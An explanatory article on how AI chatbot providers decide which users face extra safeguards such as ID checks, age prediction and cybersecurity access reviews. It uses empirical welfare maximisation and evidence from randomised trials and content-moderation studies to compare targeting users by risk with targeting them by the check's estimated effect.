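# Deciding which users receive extra AI safeguards under a budget: empirical welfare maximisation and its regret bounds

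## Which users get extra AI safeguards today, and what has to be decided?

Companies that run AI chatbots apply some safeguards to every user, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with stealing passwords. They apply others only to some users, because these use up money, staff time or goodwill. For example, a company might require a passport and a selfie, or have a human reviewer read through an account's activity. We call a safeguard of this second kind an *extra check*. No provider can look closely at everyone, so someone has to choose whom to check.

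Empirical welfare maximisation (EWM) is a statistical method from econometrics that can be used to decide which users get extra safeguards. It uses records of past cases to estimate the benefit of each rule in a fixed set of rules for choosing people, then picks the rule with the highest estimate. Econometricians have proved limits on how far that rule can fall short of the best one in the set. There is no known published case of an AI provider using EWM for safeguards, but providers do publish a fair amount about how they choose now.

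### Identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot Claude for identity documents. Claude was the first major AI chatbot to do this, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* limits the checks to "a few use cases". Users may see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks of the platform, or under other safety and compliance measures. A spokesperson was more specific in April, saying that the checks concern a small number of cases in which Anthropic sees activity that suggests fraud or abuse (Business Today, *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude*, 2026).

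A second use followed on 8 July, when a change to Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to ask for identity documents during appeals. A spokesperson said in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) that this applies to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* points out that the policy itself is vague, referring only to "certain circumstances".

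For the check, the user needs a physical government ID and a phone with a camera, and sometimes has to take a live selfie. Scans, photocopies and digital driving licences are not accepted. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, from June 2026, said the check usually took under five minutes. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, receives and holds the images. Anthropic's visible costs are the arrangement with Persona and the staff who handle failed attempts and appeals.

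Someone who fails the check gets several more attempts and can then write to Anthropic for help. Anthropic does not specify what happens to a user who ignores the prompt. It may still ban the account of a user who passes, either for breaking the usage policy or, in the June wording, for having signed up from an unsupported location. In October, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported complaints from Russian passport holders who lost their accounts after completing the check. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. Nobody has verified that nationality was the reason.

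In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, planned an identity check at a different point. Organisations that build products on its models would have to provide a government ID before using some of the most advanced ones. One ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, Singh reported in *Business Standard*. Verification is now one requirement for some models and features, and others need separate approval, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. In *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a support reply tells an applicant whose verification failed that they cannot retry but that existing models and features remain available.

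### Age prediction

OpenAI also estimates the ages of ChatGPT's users. Its model, introduced in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user discusses. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, the account moves automatically to a restricted version, which OpenAI relaunched as ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). That version reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it limits some features.

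An adult placed in the teen version by mistake keeps the account and can leave that version at any time by sending Persona a live selfie or an ID, depending on the country. Persona deletes the material within seven days, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account. An adult can also stay in the teen version indefinitely, unless OpenAI has sent a separate notice requiring verification. OpenAI's costs include the prediction system, Persona's service and presumably some lost revenue, since it shows no advertisements to these accounts. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, it applies the restrictions, so adults whose accounts contain little information about them are probably restricted by mistake more often.

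Anthropic responds more harshly to the same kind of signal. Claude's consumer product is for adults only, and *Age assurance on Claude* explains that Anthropic disables an account when there are signs that a minor is using it. The owner then receives a link to an age check run by Yoti, another verification company, and loses the account unless they pass. In *Help with age verification* (2026), a post on the AppleVis forum, a user reported that the check never recognised their face and that they would lose all their saved chats when the link expired in 28 days.

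Providers do not decide all of this. New laws in certain US states require app stores to verify ages and pass the information on. Anthropic uses this information to block people the store has marked as under 18, according to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. A provider can choose which users to check only where it has discretion, and it has none when the law requires a check for everyone in a category.

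### Checks on security work

Hacking and defending against hackers require many of the same skills, which makes computer security hard to police. OpenAI monitors it with automated classifiers, programs that label activity as suspicious or not, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers customers who use its models through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests. If suspicious activity passes set thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access to the models it rates as most capable in cybersecurity while it reviews the activity. A customer who wants access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support.

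If a business gives each of its end users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend access for only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organisation, including colleagues and paying customers. OpenAI expects the checks to affect a small portion of traffic, sometimes including legitimate research. It warns users who think a check was a mistake that giving the response a thumbs-down will not lift the check on their account. The check starts without asking users, so they cannot decline it. OpenAI pays to run the classifiers and to have people review what they flag.

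Security professionals can avoid some of these interruptions by applying for reviewed access. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, and approved users get fewer refusals on the models their tier covers. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Under OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, individuals using the most permissive models must use a stronger login from 1 June 2026, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists hardware security keys among its eligibility items. People who don't apply or are turned down keep the general models with standard safeguards but can't use the specialised security models.

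Anthropic runs a similar scheme with three tiers. Staff of its *Cyber Verification Program* aim to reply to applications within seven business days. They may refuse applicants whose main business is not defensive, whose identity they cannot confirm, or whose work ultimately serves military or intelligence customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation in depth for the highest tier. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data and have people review automated flags. Everyone else can use Claude to review code or patch known flaws, but classifiers may interrupt work such as malware analysis. Anthropic's check is probably the most expensive one described here, per applicant, for the company that runs it.

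### What the triggers measure

Users face one of these checks when a signal looks risky, their activity crosses a threshold, or they ask for a sensitive capability. The published criteria don't include an estimate of what the check would achieve for that user. OpenAI's age model estimates whether someone is under 18, but not how much the teen version would help that teenager. Even when a classifier rates traffic as highly suspicious, a week's suspension may only send a determined attacker to another account.

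Daybreak's criterion about strengthening the cybersecurity ecosystem comes closest to judging the effect of access, since it concerns the good that access might do. But it is one factor in a review of applications, and OpenAI describes no comparison between similar applicants with and without access. Outside testing has so far examined how well safeguards work. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, described tests before and after the launch of the teen version. Some protections worked, but the linked parent received no alert when a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm for 15 minutes. These tests are useful evidence of what the restricted version does, but they cannot show which real users gain most from being placed in it.

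None of the company pages above describes a rule learned from estimated effects, though providers may well study such effects internally. The users who look riskiest may also be the ones for whom a check does the most good, but that needs separate evidence.

### The decision in formal terms

Suppose that a provider can demand identity verification from accounts that do security work. The figures that follow are invented.

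It makes sense to count the provider's demand for verification as the *treatment*, whether or not the user completes the check. The provider controls the demand, and much of a check's effect may come through people who fail it or walk away. D = 1 for a user who faces the demand, and D = 0 for a user whom the provider leaves alone. For age prediction, the treatment would be moving the user into the teen version and offering verification. For OpenAI's security checks, it would be the suspension and the review.

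Each user has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is what happens if the provider demands the check, and Y(0) is what happens if it does not. Let the outcome be 1 when the account goes 90 days without confirmed misuse and 0 otherwise. The *treatment effect* for that user is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if the check prevents misuse that would otherwise have occurred, 0 if it changes nothing and −1 if it somehow provokes misuse. The provider only ever sees one of the two outcomes:

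Y = D·Y(1) + (1 − D)·Y(0)

If a user passes the check and behaves well for 90 days, no one can tell from the records whether the check deterred an abuser or inconvenienced a harmless user. More data on the same user would not help, because it would not show how that user would have behaved without the check.

Averages over groups are more tractable. Let x stand for what the provider knows about a user before it decides, such as the age of the account and the share of its requests that a classifier has flagged. The *conditional average effect* is the average treatment effect among users who share those characteristics:

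τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Among new accounts with many flagged requests, perhaps 95 in 100 would stay free of misuse without a check and 98 in 100 with one. Then τ(x) = 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, so every hundred checks would prevent three cases of misuse.

The *propensity score*, e(x), is the probability that a user with characteristics x received the check in the data the provider already holds. If the provider demanded verification from 200 of 1,000 such accounts last quarter, e(x) is 0.2. Under a strict threshold, e(x) would be 1 for every account above it and 0 for every account below.

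A *targeting rule*, π(x), specifies which users to check in future. It takes the same characteristics and returns 1 for "check" or 0 for "leave alone". For example, a rule might demand verification if the account is under 30 days old and a classifier has flagged more than 20 of its requests in the past week. The papers on EWM call this a policy, but AI companies already use that word for their terms of use.

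The *budget* restricts which rules the provider can use. It may be a capacity limit that caps the share of users checked at κ, so that P(π(X) = 1) ≤ κ. With reviewers for 500 accounts among 50,000, κ is 0.01. It may instead cap average spending per user at B, so that E[c(X)·π(X)] ≤ B, where c(x) is the cost of checking a user of type x. The second form suits cases in which costs differ a lot, as they presumably do between an automated selfie check and a full review of an organisation's security work. Under either form, the amount of misuse prevented depends on which users are checked. On average, 500 checks prevent 15 cases of misuse if they go to accounts with τ(x) = 0.03, but only one if they go to accounts with τ(x) = 0.002.

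*Welfare* is the average outcome the provider wants to raise, which here is the harm the checks prevent minus the burden they impose. *Regret* is the welfare lost by using the rule learned from data instead of the best rule among those considered.

If the provider knew τ(x) for every kind of user and the cost of each check, it could calculate whom to check. But it only has records of the users it checked and the users it left alone, and it chose between them using signals, thresholds and requests like those above. Can these records show where a limited number of checks would prevent the most harm?

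## Why not simply check the riskiest users?

A targeting rule could respond to signs of danger, as most of the published triggers do. In *risk-based targeting*, the provider predicts how likely each account is to cause harm if nobody checks it, then checks accounts starting with the riskiest until the checks run out. In *effect-based targeting*, the provider instead ranks accounts by τ(x), how much a check would change each account's outcome.

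Risk lists are common outside AI. According to *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), hospitals use them to pick patients for follow-up, universities to pick students for advising, and child-welfare services to screen hotline calls. But the paper also notes that research on targeting under a budget generally arrives at a rule based on effects, meaning how much harm the treatment would prevent for each person. The rule is to treat everyone whose predicted effect exceeds a cut-off set by the budget. To see why, suppose all checks cost the same, and one goes to a user for whom it prevents little harm while a user for whom it would prevent more goes unchecked. Moving the check to the second user prevents more harm at no extra cost. The provider can keep making such swaps until the checks go to the users for whom they prevent the most harm.

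### When the two lists differ

The figures in this example are invented. A provider has 1,000,000 accounts and can check 20,000 a month. The accounts fall into three groups, and we assume the provider knows how often each group causes a serious misuse incident, with and without a check.

| Group | Accounts | Monthly chance of an incident, no check | Monthly chance, with check | Incidents averted by 20,000 checks |
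|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 10% | 9% | 200 |
| B | 20,000 | 4% | 1% | 600 |
| C | 960,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 10 |

Group A might be professional criminals who pass the check easily with stolen passports. Group B might be opportunists who give up when asked for their name. Risk-based targeting uses every check on A and prevents 200 incidents, while effect-based targeting uses them on B and prevents 600.

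If the provider picked 20,000 accounts at random, about 400 would come from A, 400 from B and 19,200 from C, and the checks would avert 4 + 12 + 9.6, or about 26 incidents. Checking the riskiest users therefore averts nearly eight times as many incidents as checking at random, but only a third as many as the best choice. A provider that compared its risk list only with random checks would think the list was working very well.

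Suppose instead that the check cuts group A's incident rate from 10% to 3%. Checking A then averts 1,400 incidents, and both approaches choose A. Checking A averts more incidents than checking B as long as the check brings A's rate below 7%. At exactly 7%, checking either group averts 600.

More generally, write r(x) for the risk without a check and s(x) for the share of that risk that the check removes. Then

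τ(x) = r(x)·s(x)

Risk-based targeting uses only r(x). Group A has 2.5 times the risk of group B, so checking A is better only if the share of risk the check removes in A is more than 1/2.5 = 40% of the share it removes in B. The check removes 75% of the risk in B, so it would have to remove more than 30% in A. In the original figures it removes 10%, so B is the better choice.

A check can't prevent more harm than the user would have caused, so τ(x) is never larger than r(x). Even a perfect check on 20,000 accounts from group C would avert only 20 incidents. Using risk alone, the provider can rule out C but can't choose between A and B.

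Prioritising users by risk alone works poorly if average effects start to fall near the highest risk levels, or if effects vary a lot among people with the same risk. A curved relationship between risk and effect does no damage if it always rises, because the riskiest users still have the largest average effects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) is therefore slightly too strict in describing this approach as suboptimal when effects have a nonlinear relationship to risk.

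### Evidence from five randomised trials

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) tested both approaches on data from five randomised trials, in which chance decided who received the treatment. None of the trials concerned AI or online platforms.

| Trial | People in the analysis | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor households in India | 796 | One-time capital grant | Household spending |
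| National Supported Work, US | 722 | Job training | Income in 1978 |
| Surgery patients | 236 | Gargling with liquorice solution | Throat pain four hours later |
| Patients with chronic headaches | 401 | Acupuncture | Headache severity after a year |
| STAR, Tennessee | 3,712 | Kindergarten class of 13–17 pupils instead of 22–25 | Test scores |

For each trial, they trained a model on the untreated group to predict how badly each person would fare without the treatment, and used that prediction as the person's risk. They estimated treatment effects with *doubly robust scores*, which combine a model of the outcome with the propensity score and remain valid if either is right.

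Risk was only loosely related to the treatment effect. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but in the job-training trial the average benefit did not vary with risk. The estimates were very uncertain in every trial, and people with the same risk had very different estimated effects. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) similarly reports that in JTPA, another American job-training experiment, estimated gains were only weakly associated with what people would have earned without the programme, and most people did not gain at all.

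Sharma and Wilder then compared how much good each approach would do. They trained a model to predict effects from recorded features, such as age or past income, and applied it to people left out of the training. Risk-based targeting tended to beat random selection, though the confidence intervals overlapped in all five trials. Effect-based targeting clearly beat risk-based targeting only in the Tennessee class-size trial, which was by far the largest. It looked better in the job-training trial, but the intervals overlapped. The other three trials showed no clear difference. A few hundred people and a handful of features were probably too little for the model to learn from.

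The large gains described in the paper's abstract come from a different, semi-synthetic test. To imitate a very accurate model of effects, Sharma and Wilder skipped the prediction step and ranked people directly by their doubly robust scores, which draw on each person's actual outcome. No one could do this in practice, since the outcome comes after the decision to treat. With this ranking, effect-based targeting did significantly better than risk-based targeting in all five trials. But the measure of success also used the observed outcomes, so some of the gain may be luck that no real model could predict, and the gain is best read as an upper limit.

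The researchers also deliberately biased the data by removing up to 40% of it. They deleted the treated people for whom the treatment seemed to have worked best and the untreated people with the lowest estimated effects. In the semi-synthetic test, targeting by the biased effect estimates still did at least as well as targeting by risk in all five trials, and usually better, even under fairly severe bias. In the Indian trial, the advantage disappeared once 40% of the data was removed. With the features actually available, the advantage in the Tennessee trial shrank until the two approaches performed equally well. In three of the other trials, the bias made little difference because the model had learned little to begin with.

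Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of large, rich datasets, not bias. This is encouraging for AI providers, which have plenty of data, but the conclusion rests mainly on the semi-synthetic test and on one kind of bias. A provider's records could be biased in other ways, for instance if reviewers chose accounts for reasons they didn't record.

### When the people most at risk respond least

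A larger experiment gives a clearer example of risk-based targeting going wrong. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied more than 53,000 community-college students in New York who had to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 texted and emailed reminders to randomly chosen students. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 points in 2018.

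Using the 2017 data, Athey and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the university could remind only half of the students. Without reminders, 36.5% would have applied on time. Reminding a random half would have produced half of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding the half least likely to apply would have raised the figure to about 38.5%, less than a third of that gain. Reminding the half selected using a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that looks for groups that respond differently to a treatment, would have raised it to 41.2%, or about 68% of the gain. These are estimates from randomised data, since nobody ran the targeted campaigns.

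The best rule was simpler than the causal forest. It started from each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder and assumed that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to everyone's log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(x) + β·t

Here p is the probability of applying, α(x) reflects how likely the student is to apply without a reminder, and t is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the rest. Suppose a reminder multiplies the odds of applying by 1.5 (an invented figure). A 2% chance of applying rises to 3%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 95% chance to about 97%, so students in the middle gain most. Ranking students this way achieved about 75% of the gain with half of the reminders.

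When misuse is rare, the same model implies that AI providers should check the riskiest users rather than those in the middle, provided a check multiplies everyone's odds of misuse by the same factor. The effect of such a check grows with risk up to about 50%, and no group in the invented example has a risk above 10%. Groups A and B break this pattern because the check cuts the odds by about 11% in A and 76% in B. So for rare harms, the case against targeting by risk depends on whether the most dangerous users are much harder to influence. That is plausible for determined attackers, but it needs evidence.

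Companies trying to keep customers have run into the same problem, because they usually send offers to those who seem most likely to leave. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two randomised field experiments to compare this with targeting the customers most likely to respond. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letters. In the other, a Middle Eastern phone company texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Targeting by responsiveness instead of risk lowered the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the award committee's statement in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*. In some cases, offers to the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

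Another trial by Ascarza and two co-authors shows how that can happen. In a study of 65,000 people, a South American phone company contacted customers to suggest a plan that suited them better, and departures rose from 6% to 10%, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. Ascarza suspects the call reminded some customers how much they were spending. Losses were highest among customers whose usage was falling or erratic and who often exceeded their allowance. An AI safeguard could backfire too, for example if a suspended abuser learned what to hide next time. A risk score doesn't measure whether a safeguard will backfire, so a provider that uses one could spend its budget making things worse.

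In poverty programmes, the poorest households correspond to the riskiest users. In the working paper *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) asked whether the poorest are also the people whom aid helps most. They used a trial in 653 Kenyan villages, in which the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each eligible household in a random subset of the villages. From data on 4,749 households, they predicted how much each would consume without the money and how much the money would change that. They then compared the most deprived half with the most impacted half.

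Without the transfer, consumption per person was 45% lower in the most deprived half than in the most impacted half. But the transfer's effect on household consumption was 64% larger in the most impacted half. Larger households, which were better off to begin with, also tended to gain more. On an index of food security, however, there was some evidence that poorer households gained more, perhaps because the index measures food per person and every household received the same sum. Similarly, the users for whom extra safeguards most reduce the number of incidents may not be the ones for whom they most reduce serious harm.

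### The case for checking the riskiest users

The most practical argument for targeting by risk is that it needs no experiment. A provider can train a risk model on ordinary records, whereas effects are "much harder to estimate", according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The mixed results from the five trials support the point that effects are hard to estimate. Poor estimates can also mislead. In the Kenyan data, ordinary regression selected households for which it had wrongly predicted large benefits.

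This argument is limited because it depends on users' risk without a check, which a provider that has always checked everyone above a threshold has never observed for those users. More importantly, a provider can't tell from records of risk alone whether the riskiest users respond to checks. Athey and colleagues note that targeting either the students least likely to apply or those most likely to apply would have been reasonable beforehand, and only the experiment showed which was better.

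An experiment may also sacrifice less protection than it seems to. Suppose the provider in the invented example uses one month's checks on 10,000 random accounts from A and 10,000 from B. It averts 100 incidents in A and 300 in B, twice as many in total as it would avert by checking only A. Comparing checked with unchecked accounts would estimate the effect in A with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and in B with one of about 0.2, so the provider would easily notice a difference of two points. If the check had cut A's rate to 3%, the same experiment would have averted 1,000 incidents, compared with 1,400 from checking only A. That is a real loss, but it lasts only one month. A real provider would need more data, because it would have to find the groups as well as compare them.

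The provider can combine the two approaches. It can use risk to narrow a million accounts to a shortlist, since checking an account with almost no risk has almost no effect, and then run an experiment on the shortlist to learn where checks work. The best rule for the students was a similar hybrid, a simple model of effects with predicted baseline outcomes as its main input. In simulations by Athey and colleagues, such simple models did comparatively better with half the sample, while the causal forest did best when effects varied a great deal.

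Risk and effect often rise together, which also favours risk-based targeting. They did so on average in most of Sharma and Wilder's trials, and there is some mathematical reason to expect it for rare harms. If a provider has no evidence about effects, checking the riskiest users is probably a sensible default. But the students, phone customers and Kenyan households show that the opposite pattern is common enough to be worth testing for, and people who abuse AI, unlike those groups, have a motive to defeat the intervention.

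Finally, a provider might want to prioritise the gravest threats, even if this prevents fewer incidents, because some incidents do more harm than others. Effect-based targeting can account for this by weighting each incident by its harm. In the original example, checking A becomes the better choice once an average incident there is more than three times as harmful as one in B. Businesses already do something similar with money. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by how much an offer would change the company's cash flow, after subtracting the offer's cost. In its two field experiments, this approach produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

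The argument could instead be that people at high risk deserve priority even if a check does little for them. Some research on aid considers this view, but it takes a strong preference for helping those people to change the answer. In Sharma and Wilder's semi-synthetic test, a decision-maker would typically have to care at least 4.5 times as much about someone at the 75th percentile of risk as about someone at the 25th to prefer targeting by risk. No extra weight was needed where targeting by risk already did as well as targeting by estimated benefit, as it did in the Indian and surgery trials with the features actually available. In the published version of the Kenyan study, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

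The moral argument is also weaker for misuse than for poverty. A poor household has a claim to help because it is badly off, and it receives the money itself. Checking a suspected criminal is meant to protect potential victims, who have no reason to prefer a check that fails to stop the crime. The comparison with aid is closer for teenagers, since the restricted version of ChatGPT is meant to protect the users themselves. Risk-based checks may also be easier to defend to the people who face them, because "your activity looks dangerous" is a more acceptable explanation than "people like you tend to give up when we ask for a passport".

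The provider should still address group A. Even with a check on every account, A would cause 1,800 incidents a month, more than B and C together would cause without any checks. If identity checks barely affect these users, the provider should look for a more effective measure, such as closing their accounts or withdrawing the capabilities they abuse. Haushofer and colleagues similarly argue that giving cash to the households that can use it best may strengthen the case for aiming other aid programmes at the poorest.

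## What do identity checks and moderation do to people's behaviour?

In the invented example, an identity check worked far better on group B than on the riskier group A. Real providers don't know about such differences in advance. Researchers have measured how people respond to checks and penalties on wikis, social networks and a game platform, and in an Indian welfare programme, but there is less evidence from AI services.

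### Requiring an account or an ID

Requiring an account is about the mildest form of identity check. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 Wikia-hosted wikis that began requiring an account to edit. They used data from the eight weeks before and after each switch to estimate how much activity abruptly changed when the requirement began, allowing for each wiki's own trend.

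In a typical wiki, the number of edits that another user later undid fell from 44 a week to 10, or by 77%. Hill and Shaw treat these as low-quality edits. But edits that nobody undid fell too, from 617 to 409 a week, or by 34%. The requirement therefore deterred 242 edits a week, of which only 34 were bad, so the wiki lost about six good edits for each bad one it avoided. (Hill and Shaw put the figure at seven, apparently because they divided all 242 by 34.)

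Some of the loss came from editors who already had accounts, whom the new rule barely affected. They made about 37% fewer good edits after the switch, perhaps because unregistered visitors had been giving them things to respond to. This is a problem for the formal setup described earlier, which assumes that each user's outcome depends only on whether that user faces a check. If checking one person changes what others do, adding up the individual effects gives the wrong total.

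The results varied a lot between wikis. Bad edits fell in 102 of them and rose in 33, while good edits fell in 86 and rose in 50, though some of this variation is presumably noise. The data don't show which kinds of visitor stopped editing, because people who had edited without accounts left little information about themselves. There were also no comparable wikis to use as a control group. The administrators chose to require accounts, and if they did so during a burst of vandalism, some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Hill and Shaw don't claim that other wikis would see the same effects.

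People who can't prove their identity may lose something they need. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) evaluated reforms that introduced stricter biometric identification into India's largest social protection programme. The study combined large randomised experiments with natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than researchers determined who faced the change. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

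The researchers attribute most of this harm to how officials managed the transition. An AI provider should therefore treat its appeals process and deadlines as part of the check. The same selfie requirement might burden harmless users very little if staff answer appeals quickly, and a great deal if nobody does. The fall in corruption is harder to apply to AI. Corruption in a welfare programme can involve the people who hand out benefits, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the people facing the check behaved better.

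### Deleting and hiding posts

Social networks penalise the worst posts, which makes the effect of a penalty hard to measure. People who write threats differ from people who don't, and would probably behave differently afterwards whatever the platform did. A randomised experiment would solve this, but the platform would have to deliberately leave some threats online.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used a *regression discontinuity design* instead, which takes advantage of the cut-offs in Facebook's own system. A classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. To estimate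 the effect of deletion, the researchers proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They took comments whose scores were within 0.05 of the deletion threshold and gave the most weight to the closest ones. A comment just above the line is almost the same as one just below it, so the two authors should be alike on average.
2. They measured how much the chance of deletion jumps at the threshold. It doesn't go from 0 to 100%, because users report some comments below the line and other systems spare some above it. (This is why the design is called "fuzzy".) Suppose the chance rises from 20% to 70%, a jump of 50 percentage points.
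3. They measured how much the authors' later behaviour jumps at the same point. Suppose that authors just above the line go on to commit 0.06 fewer violations each in the following week.
4. They divided the second jump by the first. Crossing the line changed the treatment for only half of the authors, so the effect of an actual deletion is −0.06/0.5 = −0.12 violations per author.

In symbols, with S for the score, t for the threshold, X = 1 for a deleted comment and Y for later violations:

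effect at t = (E[Y | S just above t] − E[Y | S just below t]) / (E[X | S just above t] − E[X | S just below t])

The jumps in this example are invented, but the answer is close to the real one. The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American adults in the summer of 2022, although the comparisons included only people with a borderline comment. Among about 162,000 people with no recent violations, deletion led to 0.117 fewer later comments per person being hidden or deleted by Facebook over a week. People just below the threshold averaged 0.23 such comments, so deletion cut violations by about half.

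Deletion also discouraged ordinary posting at first. In the first week, these people posted 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13 just below the threshold. Over four weeks, the estimated loss was 2 comments and no longer statistically significant, while the reduction in violations had grown to 0.19. This trade-off is much better than the one on the wikis. Deletion also reduced violations by other people in the same discussion if that discussion had 20 or fewer comments beforehand.

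Hiding comments had almost no effect on violations in the first week. With data on 723,000 people, the estimate was an increase of 0.007, with a confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.026. A likely reason is that Facebook warns people when it deletes their comments but not when it hides them, and people can't respond to a penalty they don't know about. But Facebook also hides comments at a lower threshold, so the hidden comments are milder, and comparing the results for deletion and hiding doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

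The design has other limits. It estimates the effect only for people whose comments scored near the deletion threshold, and someone whose comment scored 0.99 might react differently. It also compares deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing, because Facebook already hides comments just below the threshold. The researchers could count only the violations that Facebook acted on, so an author who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier misses would appear to have stopped making them.

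Hiding offensive content had little effect on users' behaviour in two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) analysed 100,000 users in each trial in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*. The first trial reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because Nextdoor could hide a comment only after someone had reported it. In the second, software scored posts as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial significantly changed how often people visited or how much they posted, including how much offensive content they wrote.

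That last result is weaker than it looks, because most people in the trials were readers who did not write offensive posts. In the first trial, members wrote about 0.012 offensive comments each during the follow-up month. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect changes of 0.02 standard deviations. That is a tiny change for most outcomes, but here it equals roughly half of all offensive comments, so a drop of a quarter could easily have gone unnoticed.

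### Reporting hateful posts

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, ran an experiment from outside the platform by using Twitter's reporting button. The study collected 6,000 tweets from different users over two months and reported a random half of them. Of the 6,000, 98% contained slurs about disability and the rest denied the Holocaust. Over the next three weeks, users whose tweets were reported were about as active as the others, and the share of their tweets that was hateful fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8%. But the people the reported tweets had replied to spent 10% more time on Twitter, or about ten minutes a week. The increase was 13.4% when the tweet attacked the person it replied to.

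Jiménez-Durán concludes that moderation does not seem to make users more moderate. However, the experiment provides little evidence about people who receive a penalty, because few did. Reporting a tweet raised the chance that Twitter removed it by only 1.4 percentage points. In another 6.6% of cases, Twitter replied that it had found a violation but took no publicly visible action, though it may have locked some accounts temporarily. Even if all those authors had stopped posting hate, the average across all reported authors would have fallen by less than a tenth. The 10% rise among the people who received the replies is surprisingly large for the same reason, and it would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on that result.

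In a separate survey of 3,000 American Twitter users, Jiménez-Durán told some that Twitter acts on 9.1% of hateful tweets and the others that it acts on 3.6%. Each figure was true under a different definition of hate speech. The two groups wanted almost the same payment, about $34, to give up social media for a week.

### Who responds to a penalty?

To target checks by their effect, a provider has to know whose behaviour they change. The clearest evidence comes from *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025), which analysed two field experiments on suspension length on the game platform Roblox. One experiment suspended 511,304 users for either an hour or a day after their first violation in a month. The other suspended 262,745 users for either one day or three after their second.

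Longer suspensions led to fewer repeat offences and fewer complaints from other players. The effect lasted at least three weeks but then faded, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, which also reports that Roblox has used the findings in its own suspension policies. The experiments did not include users who were not suspended, so they show only the effect of making a suspension longer.

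Gleason and colleagues also found that longer suspensions worked better on first-time violators than on repeat violators. GGWP, which sells moderation tools, puts the reduction in reoffending at 13% for first-time violators and 4% for repeat violators. This resembles the invented example, in which the most dangerous users respond least. But if those figures are relative reductions, longer suspensions still prevent more offences per user among repeat violators if they are more than 3.25 times as likely to reoffend as first-time violators.

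The Facebook study also separated repeat offenders from first-time offenders and found no such gap. Over four weeks, deletion reduced violations by 0.28 per person among repeat offenders and by 0.19 among first-time offenders, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Facebook also suspended the repeat offenders for a day, so the two groups did not receive the same treatment.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) tested a change to what people saw in their feeds, rather than a check or a penalty. The change led people with a history of engaging with toxic posts to share fewer of them, while the least toxic users showed no significant change. The more toxic users may have shared fewer toxic posts because they saw fewer. They probably had not become less willing to share them, since treated users shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they did see, and the most toxic users increased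 that proportion most.

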